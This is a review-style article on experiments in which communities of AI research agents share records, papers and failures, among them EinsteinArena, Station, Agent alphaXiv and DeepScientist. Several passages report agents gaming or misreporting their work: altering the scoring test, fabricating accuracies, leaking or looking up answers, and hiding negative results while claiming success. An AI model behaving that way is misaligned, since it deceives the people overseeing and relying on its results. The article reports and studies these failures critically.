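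| Task | Measure | No sharing | Shared records, no comments | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hERG blocking | AUROC, higher is better | 0.853 | 0.819 | 0.867 |
| Cell communication | Odds ratio, higher is better | 0.435 | 0.908 | 0.924 |
| Protein binding | Correlation, higher is better | 0.784 | 0.714 | 0.873 |
| Language-model training | Bits per byte, lower is better | 0.9833 | 0.9814 | 0.9777 |

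AUROC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen blocker above a randomly chosen non-blocker. Bits per byte measures how well a language model predicts unseen text.

The full system scored best on all four tasks, but each number in the table comes from one run. When Gao and colleagues ran the full system three times on the hERG task, it scored 0.867, 0.830 and 0.862. The average, 0.853, equals the agents' score without sharing, so the advantage on that task may well be chance. The result for language-model training is more reliable. Three runs of the full system finished between 0.9777 and 0.9795, all clearly better than 0.9833, and the typical variation from the random seed is about 0.0007. The gaps on the other two tasks are large, but those tasks have no repeat runs.

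Agents with shared records but no comments did better than isolated agents on two tasks and worse on the other two. With only one run of each, this isn't enough to conclude that records alone do harm, but the table also doesn't show that shared records fully explain the full system's lead. Turning off comments removed the agents' way of regrouping as well as their conversation.

### What a group loses by not sharing

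In language-model training, the isolated agents seem to have done badly because they repeated each other's work and couldn't build on it. According to the logs, five of the six found the same improvement, halving the amount of text the model processes per update, within their first two experiments. Gao and colleagues estimate that such duplicates used up about a third of the budget. The agents had 50 experiments between them, or about eight each, so none could build up a long series of improvements. Some found different improvements later but had no way to combine them. The lack of analysts in this version may also have contributed, since removing the analysts while leaving everything else shared worsened the result from 0.9777 to 0.9817.

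One agent that runs all 50 experiments itself has neither problem, because it can remember everything it has tried. Gao and colleagues compare their system with such an agent, Autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy originally developed. Autoresearch reached 0.9790 after 50 experiments, much closer to the full team's 0.9777 than to the isolated agents' 0.9833. In a longer run of 83 experiments, it reached 0.9773. The team took 34 experiments to reach about 0.978, compared with 65 for Autoresearch, but their final results are too close to show which is better. On this task, sharing seems mostly to make up for what a group loses by splitting the work.

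The team had a clearer advantage on other tasks. One test started from Kermut, an existing program that predicts how mutations affect a protein. Over three runs each, the team's predictions reached an average correlation of 0.838 with the measurements, compared with 0.809 for Autoresearch. Both found that giving the program more kinds of evidence helped, but only the team found a useful way to transform the measurements the program learned from. The team's best version also raised the average correlation from 0.657 to 0.700 across a benchmark of 217 protein datasets, although the agents had developed it on just one. On 24 separate biomedical tasks, the team ranked on average at the 74th percentile of public leaderboards, compared with the 66th for Autoresearch.

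These comparisons can't isolate the effect of sharing, because the team also holds discussions, reorganises itself and uses more language-model computing than a single agent. In another test on language-model training, both systems started from the same strong program and received the same file of known dead ends. The team made seven accepted improvements in 93 experiments and Autoresearch made none in 100, a difference that access to the file can't explain.

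Adding more agents didn't reliably help either. A team of 14 did worse than the best smaller team on all three tasks Gao and colleagues tried. On one of them, a protein task without a starting program, a team of two reached a correlation of 0.874, a team of nine reached 0.670 and the team of 14 reached 0.506.

### Further comparisons with and without sharing

*The Agentic Scientist* (2026) has a simpler design. Two agents search by trial and error for better ways to train a language model, with either separate memories or a shared memory of results, run summaries and failures. Each setup had three runs. The pairs with a shared memory progressed faster and had a higher average best score, and the two agents in a pair ended up closer together. In the runs without sharing, some programs had altered the test meant to score them. A manual check caught these programs, and the comparison excludes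 their scores, which could have made working without a shared memory look better than it was.

Most of this research measures success with a score that a computer can assign. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2025), agents instead looked for interesting hypotheses in genetic data from three groups of cancer patients. Experts rated the hypotheses from agents in a network as more novel and of higher quality than those from independent agents. However, these ratings are subjective, and nobody has tested the hypotheses in a laboratory.

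Agents can also benefit from their own earlier runs. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) describes a system that carries lessons from past failures into new projects. Without those lessons, its quality score fell by 0.48 points and it completed nine out of ten projects instead of all ten. Removing the debates between its agents lowered the score more, by 1.37 points. The lessons mainly helped the system avoid known mistakes and did little to improve its best work.

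### Collaboration in the open

The most impressive results come from a project with no comparison group. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes EinsteinArena, a public website where anyone's agents can work on open mathematical problems. Each problem has a leaderboard, a discussion board and a program that scores solutions. Agents can download the best solutions and continue from them. The site opened on 19 March 2026, and by May its agents had beaten the listed record on 11 of 15 problems.

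One of these problems is the kissing number in 11 dimensions, the largest number of spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions, where the spheres are circles, the answer is six. Nobody knows the answer in 11 dimensions, so researchers look for valid arrangements with more spheres. The record stood at 582 for about 40 years, then rose to 592, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593.

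The agents tried to fit 594 spheres. The site scored each attempt by how much the spheres overlapped, so a score of zero meant a valid arrangement. Several agents had been refining an arrangement that scored about 0.156 when an agent called alpha_omega_agents submitted a different one that scored 0.0119, which others then improved. Another agent, KawaiiCorgi, started from the shared arrangement and replaced the score with a smoother function that was easier to minimise. Once the overlaps were almost zero, the numbers describing the angles between spheres were close to whole numbers, so KawaiiCorgi rounded them and got an exactly valid arrangement.

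The record is now 604, but the open collaboration raised it only from 593 to 594. Bianchi and colleagues then had agents extend the result. The agents reached 600 with the same rounding technique, found a core of 496 spheres common to the arrangements so far, and used it to construct one with 604. This later work clearly relied on the shared solution, though it was a directed project rather than an open collaboration.

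The other records vary widely in importance. One lowered a bound from 1.5028629 to 1.5028609. The largest improvement, on a problem about prime numbers, raised the score from 0.92129 to 0.99490, but Bianchi and colleagues had chosen that problem partly because people already knew much better solutions than the AI record. Some records have been short-lived. SimpleTES, a system outside the site, later beat the EinsteinArena result on a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, scoring 0.380868 against 0.380871 (lower is better).

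No group of agents worked on the same problems without seeing each other's solutions. The earlier records come from systems with different models and budgets, so we can't use them to measure what sharing added. The site doesn't collect information on who runs an agent, so it's difficult to know how much human help the agents had. The chains of influence are also partly inferred, because Bianchi and colleagues linked a solution to an earlier one if the two were similar enough, using a cut-off they had chosen by hand. The evidence of influence is stronger in the kissing-number case, because KawaiiCorgi is known to have started from another agent's arrangement.

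### Access and use

Agents don't necessarily use what they can read. *Athanor* (2026) follows four agents that trained language models over several days and could open each other's files throughout. In almost 16 hours they looked at one another's files 37 times, but they left no notes for each other and copied none of the partly trained models. The operator then told them that only the team's final submission would count. After one agent first used a new training technique, all four were using it within six hours. Of the 32 models they evaluated after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents.

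*Athanor* also had no comparison group without sharing, so nobody knows whether four agents working separately would have done worse. But every model in it was scored on a common set of tests, which let the agents see whose work was worth copying. AutoScientists and EinsteinArena also scored every attempt automatically. In AgentRxiv, people had to check the results because some of the reported accuracies were made up.

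## What happens when communities of agents write for one another?

In most of the experiments so far, agents were trying to raise a score. A scientific community usually has no such score, and its members judge what is worth pursuing partly by reading each other's papers. Two projects have let agents build a literature under roughly those conditions. Station is a closed environment with six agents, and Agent alphaXiv was a twelve-week experiment in which agents from 35 laboratories shared a server. In both, agents wrote and reviewed papers and cited one another. It is much harder to tell whether reading the papers improved their research.

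### Six agents and an Archive Room

Station, which Chung and Du presented in *The Station* (2025), began as an environment for tasks with a numerical score. Du and Chung later adapted it to research questions without a score in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026).

A run of Station lasts 300 ticks. In each tick, every agent receives one message about its surroundings and sends one reply, which can contain several actions. The agents have no internet access or human help. Six are active at a time. Three run on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, two on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and one on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They move between virtual rooms that allow different actions. In the Research Center, for instance, an agent describes an experiment in ordinary language, and a coding assistant writes the program and runs it.

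Agents publish and read papers in the Archive Room. A reviewer agent assesses each submission, using instructions modelled on the workshop guidelines of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Accepted papers stay available for the rest of the run. An agent in the room sees a list of them and can preview abstracts before choosing what to read in full, whereas AgentRxiv's agents saw only the top results for a query. A list is practical here because six agents can't write many papers in 300 ticks. It also means that a near-copy doesn't push another paper out of view.

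Agents can also post on a public forum without review. The posts outlast their authors, so an unreviewed claim can reach later agents almost as easily as a reviewed one.

### Heirs and newcomers

A Station agent can stay for at most 150 ticks and may leave once it is 90 ticks old. A new agent running on the same model then takes its place. The newcomer can start its own lineage or join an existing one. If it joins the lineage of Noesis II, for example, it becomes Noesis III and can read the private notes of both earlier agents, so each lineage has a small private archive alongside the shared one. A departing agent can also write its successor's role description.

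For its first 20 ticks, every agent can read the notes of its own lineage but can't open the shared archive or contact other agents. This isolation probably gives a newcomer time to form some ideas before it learns what everyone else is doing. An heir is only partly independent, because the notes may already reflect what earlier members of its lineage read in the archive. The 2026 experiments didn't include a version without the isolation period, so they don't measure its effect.

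Du and Chung added two mechanisms to keep agents from giving up on hard questions. The first is a Supervisor, a GPT agent that takes the role after publishing a paper and can no longer run experiments or publish. Every other agent must send it a research proposal that cites at least five papers from the Archive Room, if there are that many, and must commit to the proposed direction for at least 60 ticks. The Supervisor refuses almost all requests to change direction early, even after failed experiments. The citation requirement therefore forces agents to consult the archive just before they make a long commitment.

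The second mechanism is Meta Reflection. Every 50 ticks, an agent has to assess its own work from the viewpoint of an outside human expert, and GPT-5.5 generates the assessment whatever model the agent normally runs on. Some of the prompts address habits that could harm a shared literature, such as publishing trivial or flawed papers to look productive, or dismissing a whole class of methods after a single run.

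### Rediscovering three papers

Du and Chung tested whether Station's agents could make real findings without a score. They gave the agents the research questions and experimental materials from three papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, but withheld the answers. The first paper is about whether a program that learned a box-pushing puzzle by trial and error plans its moves in advance. The second is about finding simple mathematical structure in the outputs of language models. The third is about how recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, remember and forget.

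Before any runs, Du and Chung divided each paper's main findings into 10 to 12 parts. After each run, a separate agent went through the records, mainly the archived papers, and wrote a long report. An automated evaluator then counted a part as recovered only if the report stated a similar finding and supported it with evidence. One of the planning paper's authors also scored six reports without knowing which system had produced them, and agreed with the evaluator on 64 of 66 judgments.

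Du and Chung compared Station with two other systems. In OpenAI's Codex Multiagent-v2, a main agent assigns tasks to other agents. AI Scientist-v2, a successor to The AI Scientist, explores a branching tree of experiments. Du and Chung tested AI Scientist-v2 with each of the three companies' models, so its results appear as a range. Each percentage is an average over three runs.

| Topic of the withheld paper | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
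|---|---|---|---|
| Planning in a puzzle game | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Structure in language-model outputs | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| Memory in recurrent networks | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station's agents did worst on findings that depended on earlier ones. In the planning task, they recovered 99.1% of the findings about detecting plans inside the program but only 60.5% of those about altering the plans, which requires detecting them first. In the language-model task, they recovered every finding about whether the structure exists but only 18.5% of those about using it to predict outputs. An archive ought to be especially useful for findings like these, because an agent can start from a result another has already published.

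The models may have seen some of the answers during training, since their training data ended between January 2025 and January 2026 and the planning paper came out in April 2025. Du and Chung point out that the other systems recovered little and that remembering a finding wasn't enough to earn credit. Stephen Chung also co-wrote the planning paper, so he may have been unusually well placed to prepare a test on that subject. But Station also had a clear lead on the other two papers, which he didn't write.

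### How much did the archive contribute?

Station's lead doesn't show that its archive helped, because Station differs from the other systems in many ways. It combines models from three companies, lets agents choose their own directions and makes them stick to their choices. Du and Chung acknowledge that they didn't isolate the contribution of each component. Agents in Codex Multiagent-v2 were also told to keep a common registry of approaches, with the hypothesis, test and status of each, so the comparison isn't between agents with and without a shared record.

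More computing probably doesn't explain Station's lead. The other systems had at least as much time for experiments, on average. By tick 100 of the planning task, Station had recovered 72.4% of the findings while generating about as much text as Codex Multiagent-v2 did in a complete run.

In an ablation on the planning task, Du and Chung removed the Supervisor and Meta Reflection together, and recovery fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, still far above the other systems. The Archive Room stayed open in both conditions, so the drop doesn't measure the archive's effect.

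The ablation suggests that an archive alone may not be enough to make research cumulative. Without the two mechanisms, agents were less likely to build on earlier discoveries and more likely to keep looking for more signs of planning. They also spent less time on each direction, an average of 55.5 ticks instead of 67.0. However, removing the Supervisor also removed the requirement to cite archived papers, so agents may simply have read less. The ablation can't separate that effect from the effect of making them persist.

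Station made nearly all of its discoveries early. Across the three tasks, it had recovered 61.2% of the findings by tick 100 and 62.7% by tick 300, a difference well within the variation between runs. The original agents couldn't leave before tick 90, and any replacements would still have been in isolation at tick 100, so inheritance between generations contributed almost nothing to these early results. The shared archive might have helped, because the original agents could read one another's papers after their first 20 ticks.

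In the remaining 200 ticks, the agents could use a larger archive and inherited notes, yet the score barely rose. This may be partly because the test gives no credit for anything the original paper didn't report. Reports based on a longer record could also leave out findings that reports based on a shorter one would have included. On one group of findings about recurrent networks, average recovery fell from 25.9% to 7.4%, although the runs varied so much that this could be chance.

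### What the agents found interesting

One of the planning paper's authors also rated 24 research proposals from Station that didn't overlap with the paper's findings, and gave three-quarters of them 1 or 2 points out of 5, mostly for concentrating on minor details. Du and Chung call this kind of problem a streetlight effect, after the story of someone who looks for lost keys under a lamp because the light is better there. If agents publish many papers on easy questions, later agents will have more of those papers to read and cite.

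Two further tasks had no withheld paper. One was about hallucinations, in which models that answer questions about images describe things that aren't there. The agents found that halving the output of certain components in the last two layers raised one model's score from 28 to 35 correct answers out of 40. When Du and Chung tested the change on 1,000 other examples, three other models improved by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points, but the original model improved by only 0.8 points, from 88.4% to 89.2%. The change seems to work, but a later agent that read only the first result would expect a much larger benefit for the original model.

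The other task was on subliminal learning, in which one language model picks up a preference, such as a liking for cats, by training on apparently unrelated text from another. The agents found that the preference transferred best when the trainable part of the model was neither too small nor too large, and human researchers independently reported the same pattern. Later work showed that the pattern disappears when models of each trainable size are given a suitable learning rate and enough training data, so it didn't hold in general even though both groups had found it.

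The agents also found that training only the early layers could restore a preference that had failed to transfer. This finding held up better in Du and Chung's follow-up tests, where the method raised the model's preference for cats from 4.4% to 30.2% and also worked for four other animals.

### Thirty-five laboratories on one server

Agent alphaXiv was much larger and less controlled. The company alphaXiv, which runs a website for discussing scientific papers, organised it with researchers from MIT, Stanford, ETH Zurich and other institutions. Samuel Schmidgall, who had co-developed AgentRxiv, helped lead the project. The organisers' report, *A Society of AI Scientists*, had not been peer reviewed when it came out on 19 November 2026, according to Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026).

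The experiment ran from 19 August to 12 November. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, people chose the general research directions, supplied the computers and set the budgets. The agents came up with hypotheses, ran experiments and wrote papers. They produced 936 manuscripts and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Báo Mới gives 936 as the number of agents, which could mean there was one manuscript per agent, or the number of manuscripts may have been misreported as the number of agents.

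The most detailed account is Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026). The project grew from one laboratory to five and finally to 35. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Anthropic's Claude models. Most of the agents' experiments trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check a result by running code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from.

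Operators weren't supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. However, as Báo Mới notes, the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened, and nobody fully verified those reports, so the experiment can't show exactly how independent the agents were.

### Corrections and negative results

Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected themselves before publishing a paper, making 32 corrections in total. Early corrections may be especially useful on a shared server, because other agents can start using a claim as soon as they see it.

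The community also published many failures. Only 22.6% of the manuscripts reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, agents cited them just as often.

Many of those papers claimed too much, though. Maier reports that 68% of 552 abstracts with null results treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so failing to detect a difference doesn't prove that there is none. Agents also sometimes mistook technical faults for findings. In one case, they plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on how often they could call a model and interpreted the result as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

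The numbers may have been correct despite these mistakes. When agents recomputed headline results from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. But an agent can copy a number correctly from an output file and still misunderstand what the experiment measured.

### The Journal of Agent Research

In the final week, one laboratory founded the Journal of Agent Research, in which agents were the authors, referees and editors. According to Maier, it handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or less than four cents each. An archive could afford to review every submission at that price, but some of the journal's reviews turned out to have little value.

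Referees who read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because the authors had described the limitation there. The agent editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", so an author who admits a problem might get much the same review as one who hides it.

The editor did better by reading code. When the referees ran out of credits, the editor examined three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One program looked up the answers it was supposed to work out, another experiment gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own experiment, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew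 the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

A guest editor also turned 276 referee criticisms into programs and ran them on the papers' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, compared with 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The 49% isn't the share of papers that were wrong, because one paper can receive several criticisms and referees had already singled out these points as doubtful. The difference between the two rates does show that referees had some ability to recognise serious problems. But about half of the major criticisms didn't overturn the main conclusion, so a later agent would also be unwise to discard a paper because of a bad review.

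### Comparison with human papers

The organisers compared 202 agent papers with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models served as judges and scored the full texts with the author information removed. No people scored the papers. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives the average scores out of 10:

| Criterion | Agent papers | Human papers |
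|---|---|---|
| Conclusions match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

Maier adds that the agents' papers scored 1.27 points higher on giving enough detail to reproduce the work. But their overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories didn't differ significantly from the human ones, so the comparison gives little reason to think that joining a large community of agents makes research more rigorous.

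There are also reasons to doubt the scores. Maier reports that all 21 arrangements of text-only AI judges the project tested failed a simple check with scrambled text. If the two Gemini judges had a similar weakness, a high score might mostly reflect how a paper is written. The agents scored 9.32 for matching conclusions to evidence, yet their own journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of its submissions. The samples differed, but a gap that large suggests that at least one set of assessments was unreliable.

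Maier describes a second comparison, in which the organisers looked at what 125 agent studies and 166 human papers from major conferences contributed. All of them were on continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new tasks without losing what it learned before, which was the largest topic among the agents. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method, phenomenon or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Seventy-six percent of the human papers proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one, compared with 11% of the agent studies.

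These gaps are much larger than the novelty gap in the blind comparison, but the human papers here had been selected by conferences that favour new methods, and the agent studies hadn't gone through any comparable selection. A comparison with all human preprints on continual learning would probably show smaller, though perhaps still substantial, gaps.

### Familiar topics and shallow citations

Agents tended to choose familiar topics and make small changes to existing work, according to Báo Mới. Many of the continual-learning studies, for example, diagnosed a problem in a test that the agents had built themselves but didn't propose a solution. People had set the general directions, so they may have caused some of the concentration on particular topics. The small variations within a topic are easier to attribute to the agents, and they resemble the minor questions that Station's agents proposed.

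Báo Mới also reports that agents preferred to cite work from their own group. This is hard to interpret without knowing what else they could have cited. Agents in the same laboratory often worked on related questions, so a colleague's paper could well have been the most relevant. But the habit could also keep a mistake circulating within a group while its agents miss better evidence from elsewhere.

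Maier reports that chains of citations, in which one paper cites a second that cites a third, were no deeper than a random baseline would predict. If later papers had built steadily on earlier ones, the chains should have been long. So although the agents cited each other, the citations show little sign of a literature that builds on itself. But twelve weeks is a short time for long chains to form, especially when many laboratories joined only in the last stage. Citations are also an imperfect measure of influence, because an agent can use an idea without citing it or cite a paper that made no difference to its work.

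### Without a control group

The main Agent alphaXiv experiment had no control group of similar laboratories with the same models and budgets but no access to each other's papers and messages. The organisers also ran some smaller controlled trials. Maier writes that agents in these trials crowded around an early leader when they could see each other's scores. The trials tested the effect of displaying scores and did not measure the benefits of the whole archive.

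A study without a control group can still show that a behaviour is possible. The agent that found leaked answers in its own paper and withdrew the paper shows that agents can sometimes do this. The study can also measure how common a behaviour was in this community. For example, 20 of 62 agents corrected themselves, although the rate might be very different in a community with different models or instructions.

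The evidence doesn't show that sharing caused those corrections, because the agents might have found just as many errors if each had worked alone with instructions to check its results. The comparison with human preprints doesn't settle this, since human scientists also share papers and differ from the agents in many other ways. The citation figures for negative results don't prove that the change in credit was responsible either, because the community was growing and other conditions may have changed at the same time.

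The AgentRxiv comparison by Schmidgall and Moor is better evidence on whether access to earlier papers helps, but Agent alphaXiv offers a much larger record of what agents do with that access. The organisers published the manuscripts, code, data, reviews and messages, so other researchers can trace a claim from the experiment that produced it to the later papers that used it.

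## Can an archive tell later agents what not to try?

Later agents can learn from an archive what not to try only if earlier agents recorded their failures, and those records are only as reliable as the experiments behind them. Many of the negative results in Agent alphaXiv were overstated, and an agent that trusts one of them may skip an idea that would have worked.

### From a recorded failure to a skipped experiment

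Pruning starts with an agent checking whether anyone has already tried its idea. In an example from *AutoSci* (2026), a system proposed five ideas for speeding up programs on graphics chips. A novelty check removed one because it duplicated existing methods, and the other four went on to the next stage. Duplicates can also appear within a single batch. The system in *CodeScientist* (2025) produced so many flawed ideas, including near-copies, that the researchers picked out 50 reasonably distinct ideas by hand.

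*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that agents are likely to repeat each other's dead ends if they run on similar models and read the same literature. It proposes a public register where institutions post a hash, a short code computed from an experiment's settings, for each experiment they run. Before running an experiment, an agent would hash its own settings and look for a match. If it found one, it could skip the work, and the institution that had done it first would receive payment even for a negative result. However, changing one digit in the settings gives a completely different hash, so the register would miss a nearly identical experiment. A search by text similarity would find it, but might also match two ideas that differ in the one detail that matters.

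If an agent finds a recorded failure in the archive, it has to work out whether the failure applies to its new plan. A method that failed on 500 examples might work on 50,000. If the failure seems relevant, the agent can keep the idea on its list but try more promising ones first.

The last step is deciding when to try again. Good reasons include a better test, a bug found in the old one, and sometimes a new model. Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, argue that a failure by an AI system is evidence about that model on that date, and that researchers should repeat the attempt as new models arrive. This makes sense for a proof that an agent couldn't find, but much less for a well-run experiment in which a drug didn't bind to a protein, because a new model doesn't change how the drug binds.

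### Five thousand ideas and 21 successes

*DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from Westlake University. The system ranks ideas with the help of a growing "Findings Memory", which has three levels. An untested hypothesis is an Idea Finding. It becomes an Implement Finding when the system selects it for an experiment, and a Progress Finding if it beats the best existing method. Failed experiments stay in the memory with their results.

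A language model that has read the memory gives each new idea three scores from 0 to 100, for usefulness, quality and exploration value (how much the system could learn from trying it). The system then tests the idea with the highest priority:

priority = *w*₁ × usefulness + *w*₂ × quality + *κ* × exploration value

Suppose *w*₁ and *w*₂ are 1 and *κ* is 0.5. Idea A scores 70, 70 and 20, for a priority of 150. Idea B scores 50, 55 and 80, for a priority of 145, so A goes first. But if the memory contained a failed experiment on an idea very similar to A, the model might give A only 50 for usefulness. A's priority would then be 130, and B would go first.

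Weng and colleagues ran the system on three tasks for about a month:

| Task | Ideas generated | Ideas tested | Ideas that beat the existing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting AI-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 |
| Finding which agent caused a group's failure | 1,077 | 196 | 12 |
| Speeding up language models | 1,330 | 312 | 2 |
| Total | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 |

Only about 2% of the tested ideas succeeded. The experiments took 20,000 GPU hours, and Weng and colleagues estimate that testing every idea would have taken more than 100,000.

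To check whether the ranking helped, they also tested 100 randomly chosen ideas per task, and the success rate was effectively zero. This suggests the ranking was much better than chance, but it doesn't show how much the recorded failures contributed, because the model also judged each idea on its merits. The system may also have missed some working ideas. Even if none of the 300 random ideas worked, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as 1%, which would mean almost 50 working ideas among the 4,879.

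In a separate one-week experiment, parallel copies of DeepScientist shared a memory. They produced one success with four graphics chips and eleven with 16. Weng and colleagues suspect that the copies benefited from each other's failures as well as successes, but didn't test copies without a shared memory.

### What papers leave out

Most archives contain papers, which are a poor source of information about failures. Human researchers get little credit for describing what didn't work, so they usually describe what did. Agents also tend to leave out failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), which examines agents on 100 research tasks, finds that they claimed success while hiding negative results in 78.1% of the analyses.

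Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, call this loss the "storytelling tax". They found that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the total cost of 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. An archive could save only part of that money, since many attempts fail for reasons no earlier record would have predicted.

Their alternative to the paper is the Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a folder of linked files in four layers:

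- The logic layer contains the problem, the claims and the experiments meant to test them.
- The code layer contains the programs, with every setting and the software they need.
- The exploration graph records the branches of the research, including those that failed. Each dead end has an entry with the hypothesis, how it failed and the lesson.
- The evidence layer contains the raw results behind each claim.

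Researchers who work with a coding agent don't have to write all this themselves, because a background program reads the record of each session and adds decisions and dead ends to the folder. Another program converts existing papers, but it can't recover a failure that nobody wrote down.

Liu and colleagues compared agents that read an ARA with agents that read a conventional paper and its code. With the ARA, accuracy on 450 questions about the research rose from 72.4% to 93.7%, and accuracy on the 35 questions about failures rose from 15.7% to 81.4%. The conventional material mostly didn't contain the answers about failures, so the second result mainly confirms that agents can find failures once someone has recorded them.

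In a second test, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers, and their success rate was 57.4% without an ARA and 64.4% with one. Agents with an ARA did better on eight papers, the same on five and worse on two. Liu and colleagues had built these ARAs partly from expert checklists that filled in details missing from the papers. Agents with an ARA therefore had more information as well as a better layout, and it's hard to tell which helped more.

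### A head start that can become a limit

A third test is more relevant to pruning, because the agents had to improve on earlier work. On each of five RE-Bench tasks, two agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from the same official solution and had eight hours and $50 to beat it. One read a paper-style description of the solution, while the other read an ARA that also recorded what earlier agents had tried.

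The agent with the records made a useful first move sooner on all five tasks. One task shows how knowing about dead ends can save time. The records listed one approach as a dead end. The agent without them tried it after 19 minutes, gave up, and tried it again after 350 minutes, apparently having forgotten the first failure.

By the end, though, the agent with the records was ahead on only three of the five tasks. One of the other two was to write a fast program for computing running totals. The agent without records thought of compressing the input numbers, which nobody had tried in the recorded runs, and finished ahead. The agent with records stuck to a design recommended in them. On the other task, the agent with records tried one suggested design after another, while the agent without them spent the whole eight hours improving a single design and got a better result.

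The outcome on these two tasks reversed when Liu and colleagues used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The agent scored 0.27 with records and 0.64 without them on the first task, and 0.73 and 1.03 on the second (lower is better on both). Liu and colleagues conclude that records help most when an agent is unlikely to think of something better by itself.

This is plausible, but the comparisons seem to involve only one run per agent and task, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The records also contained advice on what to do, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about failures. Liu and colleagues removed every earlier attempt that beat the official solution, to avoid giving away the answer. An ordinary archive would include those attempts, so following it closely might be less of a handicap.

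### Failures rewritten for the next agent

In *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch*, Wang (2026) separates failures from successes more carefully. After a failed attempt, a "curator" agent reads the code and logs and writes a short record. The curator must classify the failure using fixed categories, such as whether the code or the method was at fault and whether the failure is local or general. The next agent must accept or reject each record and give a reason.

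Wang first tried this on 38 scientific programming tasks. Agents solved 12 (31.6%) on their first attempt and the same number on a second attempt without any record. With one record, they solved 14 (36.8%). Agents given a record that summarised three failed attempts solved 18 (47.4%), while agents that saw the raw code and error messages from earlier attempts solved 17 (44.7%). However, the agents with the summary got an extra attempt.

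The results were more striking on three problems about waves in fluids. Agents without records solved none, agents with records of successes solved one, and agents with records of failures solved all three. But some records of failures also contained solutions. One described how a method became unstable under the exact starting conditions of one of the three problems, and gave the amount of viscosity that would fix it.

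### Giving up too early and too late

Even a complete record of failures is of little use to an agent that won't change course. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests for research agents, includes a task on recognising dead ends because agents often persist in unproductive directions. The two tests in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* provide the best evidence on longer projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues call them shadow evaluations because each agent works on a question that human researchers studied in an unpublished paper.

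One question was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike the data it was designed for. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, largely based on small or artificial tests. It had about 110 hours left but never resumed the search, and instead wrote a paper arguing that no working detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who had worked on the original study, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

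The other agent studied the personalities that language models can take on. It planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours, but after some positive results from the first, it ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. Both agents' drafts kept failing automated review. The agents added caveats and extra checks, but neither started over.

So the agents gave up on ideas too quickly but stayed with projects too long. An archive might help an agent leave a project sooner by showing that others had got stuck in the same place. But ideas abandoned too early could damage the archive, because a later agent might read that no detector is possible and not look for one.

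Kirgis and colleagues required their agents to submit a paper, which may have encouraged the negative one. But when they repeated the tabular-data test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw much the same failures.

### When a good idea fails a bad test

One recorded failure should lower an agent's estimate of the chance that an idea works, but not to zero. Suppose 20% of ideas work, and a test fails 30% of the ideas that work and passes 5% of those that don't. Out of 100 ideas, 20 work, and 6 of those fail the test. Of the 80 that don't work, 76 fail. That makes 82 failures, so the chance that a failed idea works is 6/82, or about 7%.

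If all 82 then go through a second, independent test, 1.8 of the good ideas and 72.2 of the bad ones fail again on average. An idea that has failed twice therefore has a 1.8/74 chance of being good, or about 2%.

| Record in the archive | Good ideas | Bad ideas | Chance that the idea works |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| One failure | 6 | 76 | 7.3% |
| Two independent failures | 1.8 | 72.2 | 2.4% |
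| One failure, repeated with the same faulty code | 6 | 76 | 7.3% |

In the last row, the second test was bound to fail whether the idea was good or not, so it adds no information. If someone later finds a bug that would have made any idea fail, the first failure doesn't count either, and the chance goes back to 20%.

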